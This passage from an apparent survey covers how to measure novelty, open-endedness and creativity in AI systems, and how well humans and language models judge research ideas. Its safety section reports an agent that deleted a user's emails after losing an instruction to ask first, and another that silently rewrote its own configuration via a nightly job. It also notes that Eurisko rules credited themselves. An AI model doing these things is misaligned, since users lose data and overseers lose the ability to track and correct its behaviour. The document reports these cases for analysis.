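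Suppose the model represents molecules as strings of carbon atoms. A longer string is variation. A ring is an innovation, because the model has to change but the concepts "atom" and "bond" are still enough to describe it. A molecule that copies itself would be emergence if the meta-model had no concept of parent and offspring. Taylor's *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2019) developed the scheme into exploratory, expansive and transformational open-endedness, names that recall Boden's.

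As with Wiggins's rules, the result depends on who wrote the model. A chemist whose model already let atoms join in any pattern would classify the ring as variation, so the evaluator again has to write down the model before the run.

### Programs that pursue novelty

Novelty can also be a program's goal. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search, published in 2011, rewards a behaviour for differing from earlier ones and ignores whether it makes progress. The novelty of a behaviour $x$ is its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours on record, $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$:

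$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

If a maze's exit lies just behind a wall, a robot rewarded for getting closer to the exit may get stuck against that wall. Novelty search stops rewarding the robot for reaching the dead end once it has been there often enough, so the search moves on. Ignoring the goal can sometimes be the better way to reach it, because the steps that lead to a solution may look nothing like the solution.

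Many curious agents earn a reward when they fail to predict what they see, which draws them to unfamiliar places. If the maze contains a television showing random static, such an agent may stay in front of it indefinitely, because it can never predict the next frame and so keeps earning the reward. An evaluator who measures novelty by perplexity has the same problem, because random letters are also unpredictable and would score as highly novel.

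### Novelty to an observer who learns

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, proposed a definition that excludes static. A system produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, \dots$, which might be designs, papers or strategies in a game. An observer who has seen the first $t$ of them predicts a later one, $X_T$, and $\ell(t,T)$ is the error in that prediction. The system is novel if

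$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

This means that an observer who stops learning at any time $t$ will always meet something later that is harder to predict. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t < t' < T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so a longer history always makes a given artifact easier to predict. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over any randomness in the system. A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable.

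Static fails mainly on novelty, as do repeated throws of a fair die. An observer gradually learns that all six faces are equally likely, so the throws are learnable at first. After that, the average error stays at $\log_2 6$, or about 2.58 bits, and no later throw is harder to predict than an earlier one. Because the error has stopped falling, the throws no longer meet the strict condition for learnability either. A television that switches at random between unrelated kinds of noise fails on learnability instead. Each new channel may be a surprise, but seeing the earlier channels does not help an observer predict it.

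A program that reads out an encyclopaedia can look open-ended for a long time, although it invents nothing. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading Wikipedia articles in order of increasing complexity. Later articles are hard to predict from earlier ones, but the earlier ones make them easier to follow. Knowing what a derivative is, for example, helps with the article on the chain rule. The sequence stops being learnable when the reader begins to forget earlier articles. If the articles cover a narrow subject, such as elliptic curve cryptography, the sequence stops being novel once the reader has understood everything. An observer who had memorised the encyclopaedia would find no novelty in it from the start.

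Whether AlphaGo's play counts as novel also depends on the observer. Expert players keep finding its strategies surprising and instructive. An observer who knew perfect play would find nothing new, and an average player eventually can't learn from moves that are so unusual.

The result also depends on how long the system is observed. AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, kept gaining abilities for about a month of training before its progress began to level off. Hughes and colleagues therefore call it finitely open-ended. Someone who watched for only a week would have had little reason to expect the plateau.

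A much simpler program passes forever. It tosses a coin repeatedly, adds 1 for heads, subtracts 1 for tails and prints the running total. The best prediction of any future total is the current one, and the average squared error of that prediction is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] = T - t$$

An observer who has seen 10 tosses predicts the 20th total with an error of 10 and the 110th with an error of 100, so the coin-tossing program is novel. After 15 tosses, the observer's error for the 20th total falls to 5, so the program is also learnable. By this definition, the program is open-ended on any time horizon.

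Hughes and colleagues could exclude the coin-tosser by arguing that the observer's choice of error measure represents what the observer finds interesting, and that nobody is interested in the total. The exclusion would then come from the choice of measure rather than from the two conditions. An evaluator can deal with this particular case by showing two observers the latest output and only one of them the earlier history. The history does not help predict the next coin total, but it does help predict the next encyclopaedia article.

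An evaluator could train a prediction model on a system's first 100 outputs, then freeze one copy and let another keep learning. Combining the two copies' prediction errors into a single score would be a mistake. Hughes and colleagues point out that if artifacts become too complex for people to understand, the system is no longer open-ended for human observers and may also be unsafe. A combined score could therefore fall just as overseers stopped understanding what the system was doing. If both errors stay high, the outputs may be noise or ideas that the observer can't follow, and someone has to find out which.

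### Safety tests on a system that keeps changing

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt this definition and draw a warning from it. If some later output will always be harder to predict, a safety test carried out today may not cover it. They write $h(A)$ for the harm done by an output $A$ and $M_t$ for the observer's state of knowledge at time $t$. The estimated risk is

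$$R_t(A) = \mathbb{E}[h(A) \mid M_t]$$

A safety certificate fails over time if one output has an acceptable risk, $R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon$, but a later one does not, $R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon$. Sheth and colleagues therefore want testing to continue for as long as the system runs, and suggest limiting how much successive outputs can differ. They also claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must reduce the third, but they only illustrate this trade-off and do not derive it.

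Their examples come from OpenClaw, software for running AI agents. One agent began deleting a user's emails after its memory-saving mechanism discarded an instruction to ask first. Another scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to the agent's own configuration file, and nobody noticed the resulting drift in its behaviour for two weeks.

The best reply is that unpredictable outputs need not be harmful. The coin-tosser's totals keep getting harder to predict forever, yet $h$ is zero for every one. Overseers can often limit what a system is able to do without predicting what it will do, for example by confining it to a simulated game. To infer danger from novelty, one must also assume that some of the unpredictable outputs will be harmful and will get past the safeguards. This is plausible for an agent that can send emails and run code.

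The email case supports the argument only weakly, because the agent continued its task after losing an instruction and did nothing especially new. The configuration file is a better example, because the agent changed the instructions that governed its later behaviour, and test results from the earlier version no longer applied to it.

Hughes and colleagues hold that researchers should pursue safety and open-endedness together, because the right safeguards may depend on the system's design. The two groups disagree less than the title of the position paper suggests. Sheth and colleagues say they do not want broad limits on development, and they emphasize examining the risks before large-scale deployment.

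### Inventing concepts and the standards to judge them

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, focus more on what a system must be able to do internally to keep innovating. They argue that current systems have a vocabulary gap, meaning that the systems recombine concepts they were given and rarely invent and keep new ones. They also argue that current systems have a verifier gap, because the systems can't judge a new concept whose value will appear only later, perhaps by standards that do not yet exist.

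Cao and Yang rank systems on four levels. A chatbot that answers once, using a fixed set of concepts, is on the lowest level. Systems such as AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly improve their answers against a fixed checker, are on the second. DreamCoder is on the third. It saves recurring fragments of its programs as functions for later use, but people still supply the tasks and the standard of success. The top level requires a system to invent both concepts and standards, and in July 2026 Cao and Yang placed no system there.

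They also propose a test for whether a new concept $\pi$ is useful. Let $L^B(f)$ be the length of the shortest solution to task $f$ that a solver can find within a search budget $B$, or infinity if it finds none. Let $L_\pi^B(f)$ be the same quantity once the solver has the concept, and $c(\pi)$ the length of the concept's own description. Over a family of tasks $F$, the concept must satisfy

$$c(\pi) + \sum_{f \in F} L_\pi^B(f) < \sum_{f \in F} L^B(f)$$

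and must also make some previously unsolvable tasks solvable. On the domino puzzle, counting colours would do this for boards too large for the solver to search.

The two conditions do not work well together. If any task was unsolvable before, the right-hand side is infinite, so a concept of any finite length satisfies the inequality if every task is now solvable. If one task remains unsolvable, both sides are infinite and the concept fails, however useful it is. An evaluator can avoid this by adding up lengths only for tasks solvable both before and after, and counting the newly solvable ones separately. The result would measure how useful a concept is, but not whether the system invented it or learned it in training.

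Cao and Yang's own paper contains some of the evidence against the two gaps. They accept that DreamCoder invents reusable functions and that the Red Queen Gödel Machine revises its evaluator along with its solver. They reply that DreamCoder invents them only in narrow, formal settings, but ordinary improvements may broaden its range. A person or system with a fixed vocabulary can also define a new concept in existing words, and an agent that can save the definition can use it again. Cao and Yang also say that no current system would form the concept of number from scenes of apples and chairs if it had never been trained on mathematics, but they describe this as a thought experiment and report no test of it.

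Much harm requires no reframing. Similarly, a system on the second level could search for a way to break into a computer without closing either gap, because the standard of success already exists. Closing the verifier gap would create a different danger, which Lenat encountered in the 1980s with Eurisko, the successor to AM. Eurisko could revise its own rules, including those for deciding what was worth pursuing, and some rules survived by assigning credit to themselves.

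## Using people and language models to judge novelty

Unlike Eurisko's rules, an outside judge does not score its own work. A judge can also read an argument, and so might notice that counting colours on the domino board is a different approach from placing dominoes, a difference that a word-distance score misses. But judges disagree with one another and take time, and it is not always clear what their ratings measure.

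### Panels of experts

The best-known procedure is the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile set out in 1982. It treats a product as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. The judges must know the field, but the researcher doesn't train them or define creativity for them. Each judge sees the products in a different random order and rates them against one another, not against the best work in the field. The judges also rate other qualities, such as technical skill, so that the researcher can check whether the creativity ratings only reflect how well the products are made.

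The researcher then works out how reliable the panel's average rating is. If $r$ is the average correlation between two judges, the average of $k$ judges has a reliability of

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

When $r$ is 0.3, a panel's reliability is 0.46 with two judges and 0.81 with ten. Researchers commonly accept 0.7, so a panel can meet that standard even if any two of its members agree rather little. Adding judges cancels out individual noise, but not mistakes that the judges share. For example, if none of the ten has read the paper a program copied from, they may all agree that the output is original.

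Non-experts are cheaper judges, but they are not a safe substitute for experts. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, had 10 experts and 106 non-experts rate 205 poems. The non-experts' ratings were inconsistent with one another and did not match the experts' ratings. Tracking a trend is also difficult because judges rate outputs relative to one another, so scores from two sessions are not comparable. An evaluator who wants to know whether this year's model is more inventive than last year's has to mix the outputs of both and pay a panel to rate them all together.

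### Components of creativity, and tests of imitation

A single creativity rating also hides what the judges were responding to. Anna Jordanous's *A Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems* (2012), known as SPECS, has the evaluator say so in advance. The evaluator first states what creativity means, both in general and in the domain at hand, then turns that definition into explicit standards, and finally tests the system against each standard. To supply a general definition, Jordanous compared the vocabulary of 30 academic papers about creativity with that of 60 papers on other subjects, and grouped the words typical of the first set into 14 components:

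- originality; value; generation of results; variety, divergence and experimentation
- domain competence; general intellect; thinking and evaluation; dealing with uncertainty
- independence and freedom; active involvement and persistence; progression and development
- intention and emotional involvement; social interaction and communication; spontaneity and subconscious processing

The evaluator weights the components for the domain. Emotional involvement, for example, may matter a good deal in jazz and hardly at all in chemistry. No component corresponds to changing the rules of a conceptual space, though an evaluator could add one at the first step. SPECS doesn't specify which judges or tests to use, so there is no general figure for how well its users agree. Using it takes more work than collecting a single rating, because someone must justify the weights and the judges must assess each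 component separately.

A Turing-style test seems to take much less work. Judges see work by people and by a program, and the program passes if they can't tell which is which. In *The Interrogator as Critic* (2009), the composer Christopher Ariza objected that most musical versions are not Turing tests, because the listeners only hear the program's output and cannot question it. Pease and Colton (2011), in *On Impact and Evaluation in Computational Creativity*, argued that such tests reward pastiche and superficial polish, and penalise a program whose work is good in a way that no person's would be. For example, a program that prints forgotten human poems would pass, while a program with a strange new approach might fail because of the strangeness, even though a safety test should flag the second program and not the first.

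### How people rate research ideas

Most current work on judging novelty concerns research proposals, where the evaluator can at least look for an earlier paper with the same idea. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran the first large comparison of ideas from experts and a language model. They paid 49 experts in language technology $300 each to write an idea, generated others with the model, and rewrote them all in the same style. Seventy-nine experts, paid $25 a review, then judged the ideas without knowing their origin. On a scale from 1 to 10, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the experts' 4.84. But the reviewers agreed only slightly. When half of them picked out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half sorted those ideas the same way 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

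The result did not hold once the ideas were carried out. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same researchers had 43 experts each spend more than 100 hours carrying out randomly assigned ideas. When reviewers read the finished papers, scores for the model's ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. Novelty scores may have fallen partly because a full paper gives reviewers more to compare with earlier work. But carrying out an idea doesn't change what had been published before it, so reviewers probably also gave lower novelty scores to ideas that had turned out badly.

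Reviewers also miss copying when nobody asks them to look for it. In *All That Glitters is not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for plagiarism in 50 AI-written research documents. The experts found that 24 percent paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from one, without crediting the original. Automatic plagiarism detectors did not reliably catch these cases.

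Agreement improves when judges work from the same papers. In Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, two of the researchers labelled 51 ideas as novel, moderately novel or not novel. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the judges agree and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.64, and some disagreements arose because the judges drew on knowledge beyond the papers provided. In a second round they used only those papers and dropped the middle category, and kappa rose slightly to 0.68. They disagreed on eight ideas, four of them because one judge had overlooked a detail.

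Those two judges had also written their definition of novelty together, and it was generous. An idea counted as novel if it differed from every retrieved paper in its purpose, mechanism or evaluation method, combined these in a unique way, or applied them in a new domain.

### Testing a judge by changing the literature

Researchers usually check automatic novelty scores against human ratings, which is a problem if the ratings reflect something other than novelty. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, first tried human ratings as the standard and then replaced them. They used reviews from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that asked reviewers to rate technical and empirical novelty separately in 2022 and 2023. For each kind of novelty, they took the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on which reviewers agreed, and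 compared the ratings with the scores of existing automatic systems.

RAG-Novelty retrieves related papers and has a language model rate novelty from 1 to 10. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the technical ratings, compared with 0.18 for the next best system. Liu and Zhai then replaced the literature retrieved for each paper with literature retrieved for another paper chosen at random, and the correlation was still 0.68. Since the system did about as well with irrelevant literature, it can't have been comparing the paper with earlier work. It was apparently judging the paper's quality from its title and abstract.

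The reviewers' own ratings also tracked quality. For 93.5 percent of the papers, a high or low rating for technical novelty matched the decision to accept or reject. Among accepted papers alone, no system's correlation exceeded 0.15. This is weaker evidence than the swapped literature, because removing the rejected papers also removes most of the variation in novelty, which would lower even a good measure's correlation.

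Their replacement needs no ratings. They vary the reference pool, the body of earlier work against which the evaluator scores a paper, because changing the pool should change the score in a predictable direction. Let $s(P, C)$ be the novelty score of paper $P$ against pool $C$. Three axioms say how it should move:

- **Redundancy.** The score falls as the pool covers more of the paper. If the pool gains a copy of the paper, then $s(P, C \cup \{P\}) < s(P, C)$.
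- **Relevance.** The score rises as the pool becomes less relevant. Against papers from a distant field, $s(P, C_{\text{far}}) > s(P, C)$.
- **Temporality.** The score falls as the pool moves later in time. If $W_4$ holds the newest papers from before $P$ and $W_+$ the same number from after it, then $s(P, W_+) < s(P, W_4)$.

Liu and Zhai tested ten systems on papers from ten areas of AI research, sampling 100 papers in each. Four systems used embedding distances, one matched words, and five used language models. For six of these systems, the table gives the share of papers on which the system's score moved in the right direction. An unchanged score counts as a failure, so a system that rarely changes its score can do worse than chance.

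| Change to the pool | Distance to nearest paper | Density of nearby papers | NovaScore | AI Scientist's check | RAG-Novelty | ARC word filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Add a paraphrase | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Spread a quarter of the paper's claims over other papers | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
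| Use a distant field | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Use later papers instead of recent earlier ones | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

Simple distance measures catch copies almost perfectly, but they depend on finding one paper that resembles the whole, and none exists when the ideas are spread across several papers. NovaScore breaks a paper into claims and checks each one against the pool. Its score changed about as much when the claims were scattered across papers as when they were all in one, but it missed more than a quarter of exact copies. OpenNovelty, which writes an assessment and cites its evidence, was the exception. On 50 papers from each of two areas, it traced 76 to 78 percent of the scattered ideas to the papers that held them, and it raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered cases.

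The nearest-paper score did worse on real novelty disputes than on planted ones. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which an ICLR reviewer cited an earlier paper to question a submission's novelty. Adding the cited paper lowered the score in only 25 percent of these cases, because that paper was typically the eighth closest to the submission.

Liu and Zhai acknowledge that a system could satisfy all three axioms and still judge novelty badly. They also point out that combining known claims into a coherent whole can itself be a contribution, which a claim-by-claim score does not measure.

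### Catching copies without rejecting new ideas

Systems that automate research use novelty checks to decide which of their ideas to pursue, so a false alarm can make them drop a good one. In October, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often these checks reject new ideas and how often they accept old ones, in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*. They had a language model disguise each of 95 recent papers as a new proposal in four ways, from a change of voice to a rewrite with a different motivation and theoretical starting point. A good check should reject all 380 disguised papers when the originals are in the pool of papers it compares them with, and accept them when the originals are not. It should also accept another 400 proposals that a model wrote from older papers, each containing at least one contribution that researchers later published.

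| Check | Disguises rejected, original in pool | Disguises rejected, original removed | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ARC word filter | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The first check caught every copy by rejecting nearly everything. ClaimNov, the researchers' own system, extracts a proposal's claims and has a language model rate how fully each of the nearest earlier claims covers them. If $e_1, e_2, \dots$ are those ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, highest first, the coverage of claim $c$ is

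$$a(c) = \frac{e_1 + 0.5\,e_2 + 0.25\,e_3 + \dots}{1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots}$$

The novelty of the whole proposal is one minus a weighted average of these coverages, with a weight of 0.4 for claims about the problem, 0.3 for results, 0.2 for methods and 0.1 for resources such as datasets. A claim that one earlier paper covers completely and nine others do not mention is not new, but its coverage is only about 0.5. To compensate, a second language model reads the matched claims and gives the verdict. With the number alone, the system caught 349 disguises instead of 367.

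ClaimNov also kept most proposals that were only partly borrowed. When the researchers inserted one known contribution into each of 100 new proposals, ClaimNov kept 91 and CoI-Agent kept 76. These figures probably overstate how well all the checks work. The checks had to match each disguise against a pool of at most 20 papers, and the same model that wrote the disguises and proposals also served as the judge.

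### Language models as judges of ideas

Rating an idea's novelty is a broader task than finding a paper that matches it. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) tests the broader task with RINoBench, a set of 1,381 research ideas drawn from the same two years of ICLR submissions. A model reads an idea and its related work, then rates the idea's novelty from 1 to 5. Level 3 includes new combinations of known approaches, and level 5 is for ideas that may open new research directions.

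The main score is macro F1. For each level, F1 combines the share of a model's ratings at that level that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and macro F1 averages the five results. GPT-5, the best of seven models, scored 17.2 out of 100, while picking levels at random would score about 18. GPT-5's ratings were off by 0.93 of a level on average, while answering "3" every time would have been off by 0.86. No model beat random picking on macro F1 or the constant answer on average error, yet the models' written reasons closely resembled the reviewers', so plausible reasons are poor evidence that a rating is correct. The reviewers' scores may be partly responsible for the poor results, since they come from the same ratings that Liu and Zhai found to be entangled with quality. The test also covered only models from 2025 or earlier.

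*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) used newer models as judges. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 research questions that a language model reconstructed from 746 published computer-science papers. Other models wrote five questions from each set of background papers. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared the best of the five with the question reconstructed from the published paper. Two human experts also judged which question was less obvious in 50 of these comparisons.

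| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the researchers' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Some of this gap comes from the design. If a judge scored six equally good questions at random, without ties, the highest-scoring of five would beat the sixth five times out of six, or 83 percent of the time. Gemini's 82 percent therefore does not by itself show a bias towards machine-written questions. The published questions also had an advantage because they came from some of the most cited papers in their fields. Still, neither expert shared the models' preference. The experts agreed with each other in 60 percent of cases, compared with about 49 percent expected by chance given how often each chose each answer (a kappa of roughly 0.2).

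The experts complained that many of the generated questions were narrow, making small adjustments to a background paper and presenting them as gaps in the literature. Embedding similarity missed this and placed the researchers' questions closer to the background papers. Asking a model directly worked better. Sinhahajari and colleagues had Gemini rate how closely each question was tied to a single source, on a scale from 0 to 3, and GPT-5.5's questions averaged 1.35 while the researchers' averaged 0.47. Gemini had preferred the narrow questions, but it still rated them as narrower when asked about this specifically. This favours Jordanous's approach of naming components over asking for a single verdict.

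### Research taste

An evaluator may care less about novelty than about whether a system can tell which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this in August on proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher scored one proposal at least two points out of five above the other and reported strong confidence.

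The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. With 92 pairs, 60 percent is barely distinguishable from guessing. None of the other models did better than chance. Fable 5's score rose with longer reasoning, from 48 percent at low effort to 60 percent at the maximum.

The human figure depends heavily on selection. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues traced 23 percent of the disagreements to different expectations about how AI systems behave, 21 percent to different weightings of importance, feasibility and novelty, and 17 percent to one person misreading the proposal. Time was also short, with about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four to discuss it. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *TASTE*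 doubted that either the people or the models had enough to form a considered opinion.

Changing the order of the proposals also shifted the models' stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, and the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. These are faults in judging proposals generally. TASTE measures overall preference, so a perfect score would not show that a model could recognise a new idea.

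*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses later research in place of judges. Its developers cut off the literature of four research areas at the end of 2025, had AI agents write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what each community published in 2026. The agents fell well short of matching the published work, though they found the directions people were working on more easily than the specific approaches people took. This is a fair test of whether agents think like a research community, but an agent would score poorly for even a good reframing that nobody in the community had thought of.

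### Telling a reframing from an unusual combination

None of these studies shows that a judge can tell a reframing from an unusual combination, and most did not test this. Shahid and colleagues' definition counts both as novel. RINoBench comes closest to testing it, with combinations at level 3 and new directions at level 5, and all four reasoning models tested scored zero on level 5. But no reviewer had sorted the ideas into these categories. Schopf and Färber averaged the reviewers' novelty scores and divided the range into five levels, so a combination with unusually high scores could be placed at level 5.

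Checking claims one at a time may hide a reframing. Suppose someone has already settled the domino puzzle by exhaustive search, and a program then finds the colour proof. Earlier work fully covers the problem and the result, and only the method is new. By ClaimNov's weights, the proof's novelty is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The new idea is to use the colouring of a chessboard to avoid the search. If the check divided the method into smaller claims, it would find those in earlier work too, because the colouring is common knowledge.

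Catching disguised papers is still useful here, since it shows that a judge can recognize the same contribution under a different motivation. An evaluator could test for the opposite skill with pairs of unfamiliar, correct solutions to the same problem, where only one solution depends on dropping a listed assumption. The judge would have to identify that solution and explain where it would fail if the assumption were restored. The evaluator could then use Liu and Zhai's method to remove the assumption from the problem statement. A judge that still reported a reframing would be responding to how the solution sounds. Much of the work of preparing such pairs is finding problems that no one can solve while keeping the original assumptions, and a correct answer to such a problem is already evidence of a reframing, even without a judge.

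## Setting problems that require a change of representation

Psychologists have collected such problems for about a century to learn why people get stuck and then suddenly see a solution. One leading explanation is representational change theory, which Stellan Ohlsson proposed and Günther Knoblich and others developed. *Search and insight processes in card sorting games* describes it as extending an older theory in which people solve a problem by searching through its possible states. Ohlsson added that people's prior knowledge shapes how they represent a problem, which limits where they search. If the solution lies outside those limits, they reach an impasse.

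A solver who is stuck can make progress in two ways. They can relax a constraint they had unknowingly imposed on themselves, or they can break a familiar group of elements into its parts and regroup them, which is called chunk decomposition.

Knoblich's matchstick problems call for both. Each is a false equation in Roman numerals that the solver must correct by moving one stick. IV = III + III is easy, because moving the I to the other side of the V gives VI = III + III. I = II + II is harder, because people are used to leaving the operators in a sum alone. The solver has to take the upright stick from the plus sign and add it to a numeral, which gives I = III − II. III = III + III requires an even stranger move, turning the plus sign into a second equals sign. *The modulating role of sources of difficulty in interactive matchstick algebra* lists the three constraints involved, which concern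 values, operators and the form of a whole equation. The arithmetic is trivial throughout, so when an adult fails, the cause is probably how they represent the problem.

According to *Insight into the ten-penny problem*, Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon held that these problems need no special theory because they are ordinary search problems with a huge or badly defined search space. Kaplan and Simon got more people to solve the domino puzzle by making its crucial features more noticeable.

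*Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) combines the two views by asking when a change of representation is worth the effort. Let $C(\pi, X)$ be the cost of finding and carrying out solution $\pi$ to problem $X$. With its present stock of abstractions, the least a solver can pay is

$$\min_{\pi} C(\pi, X)$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the solutions it can build from that stock. A solution may exist but cost more than the solver can afford, and the paper proposes that such a bottleneck is the signal to look for a new representation. Since computers may not need to reframe where people do, the test designer has to make the old approach too expensive for the system under test.

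### How habit hides a shorter solution

In the 1940s, the psychologist Abraham Luchins showed that practice can blind people to an easy answer. He asked them to measure out an exact amount of water using three jugs. Suppose the jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 quarts and the target is 100. The solver fills the largest jug, then pours off 21 quarts once and 3 quarts twice:

$$127 - 21 - 3 - 3 = 100$$

After several problems with this solution, Luchins gave people jugs of 23, 49 and 3 quarts and a target of 20. The long method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but so does 23 − 3. Most people who had practised the long method kept using it, while those who had not nearly always used the short one. Luchins then gave them jugs of 28, 76 and 3 quarts and a target of 25. The long method fails here, because 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42, yet many practised solvers never noticed that 28 − 3 = 25.

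The short solution uses the same jugs and the same kind of pouring, so in Wiggins's terms, finding it requires changing the search rules but not the space. Jug problems therefore test whether a solver can drop a habit, which is only part of reframing.

Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, looked for a similar effect in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. They used sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the solver can cancel the sevens, and 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, where there is no shortcut. Each model attempted six problems of one kind, with or without first seeing examples of the other kind. If seeing problems without a shortcut had created a habit, the models should have done worse on the shortcut problems afterwards. In five of six comparisons they did as well or better.

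Haq and colleagues still concluded that the models had a mental set, because the models took three steps instead of one when prompted to reason step by step. But the models took three steps whichever problems came first, so the prompt is a more likely cause than habit. The scores are also unreliable, because three of the twelve answers in the printed key are wrong. For example, the key gives 15 as the answer to 14 + 5 + 3 = ? + 3, which should be 19. Marked against this key, a model that made no mistakes would score four out of six on the shortcut problems and five out of six on the long ones, which are the highest scores in the study.

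### Riddles with the trick removed

Japanese children's riddles often depend on hearing a word in a second way. A familiar one asks which *pan* (bread) nobody can eat, and the answer is *furaipan*, a frying pan. In *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 201 riddles to 38 models that could not look anything up. On a subset of 120, people averaged 52.9 percent, models built to reason before answering averaged 17.6 percent, and other models averaged 7.6 percent. GPT-5, the newest model tested, scored within the margin of error of the human average, so the low model averages are weak evidence of how later systems would perform.

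Some models found the correct answer and then discarded it. In 5 to 39 percent of the cases that four models got wrong, the correct answer appeared in the reasoning log before the model gave a different final answer. The researchers counted any log containing the exact text of the answer, so the count probably includes some chance mentions. Even so, as with Universe of Thoughts, scoring only final answers would miss some successes.

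The study had no matching questions without wordplay, so a model may have failed because it knew too little about how Japanese words sound. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) includes such a comparison in English. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is no puzzle to solve. The researchers gave 30 such pairs to nine models, ten times each, and gave six items to each of 100 people.

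Models solved 84.9 percent of the real riddles and 50.7 percent of the altered ones, while people solved 50.5 and 80.5 percent. When models got an altered riddle wrong, they had invented a trick 90.8 percent of the time. An evaluator who used only the real riddles would have concluded that models were much better than people at reinterpreting a problem.

Memorisation explains part of this. Given the first 40 percent of each riddle, models could complete up to 43 percent of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and to fail the altered version. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation, so they might do better if they could reason at greater length. Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 91 percent across both kinds of riddle.

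### Changing course in the middle of a solution

Models that reason in writing sometimes stop, write "wait", and try something else. This looks like the end of an impasse. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested whether it is, using more than a million reasoning records from small Qwen and Llama models. They saved copies of each model at intervals during training. For a given problem, copy $k$ has an "Aha!" moment if it meets three conditions:

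$$P_i(\text{correct}) < \delta_1 \quad \text{for every earlier copy } i$$

$$P_i(\text{shift}) < \delta_2 \quad \text{for every earlier copy } i$$

$$P_k(\text{correct} \mid \text{shift}) - P_k(\text{correct}) > \delta_3$$

Earlier copies usually failed and seldom changed strategy, and the present copy does better than its average when it changes strategy. The researchers set the thresholds $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$ and $\delta_3$, and GPT-4o labelled the shifts in strategy.

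Shifts of any kind appeared in 6.3 percent of the records, and moments that met all three conditions were even rarer. The smallest model's answers were correct 2.6 percent of the time when they contained a shift and 16.4 percent of the time when they didn't. That gap exaggerates the harm, because about five in six of the shifts came from sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. On mathematics alone, the figures were 14 and 33 percent. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, the difference shrank to about 8 percentage points. On cryptic crosswords, answers with a shift were correct more often, though not significantly so after the same adjustment.

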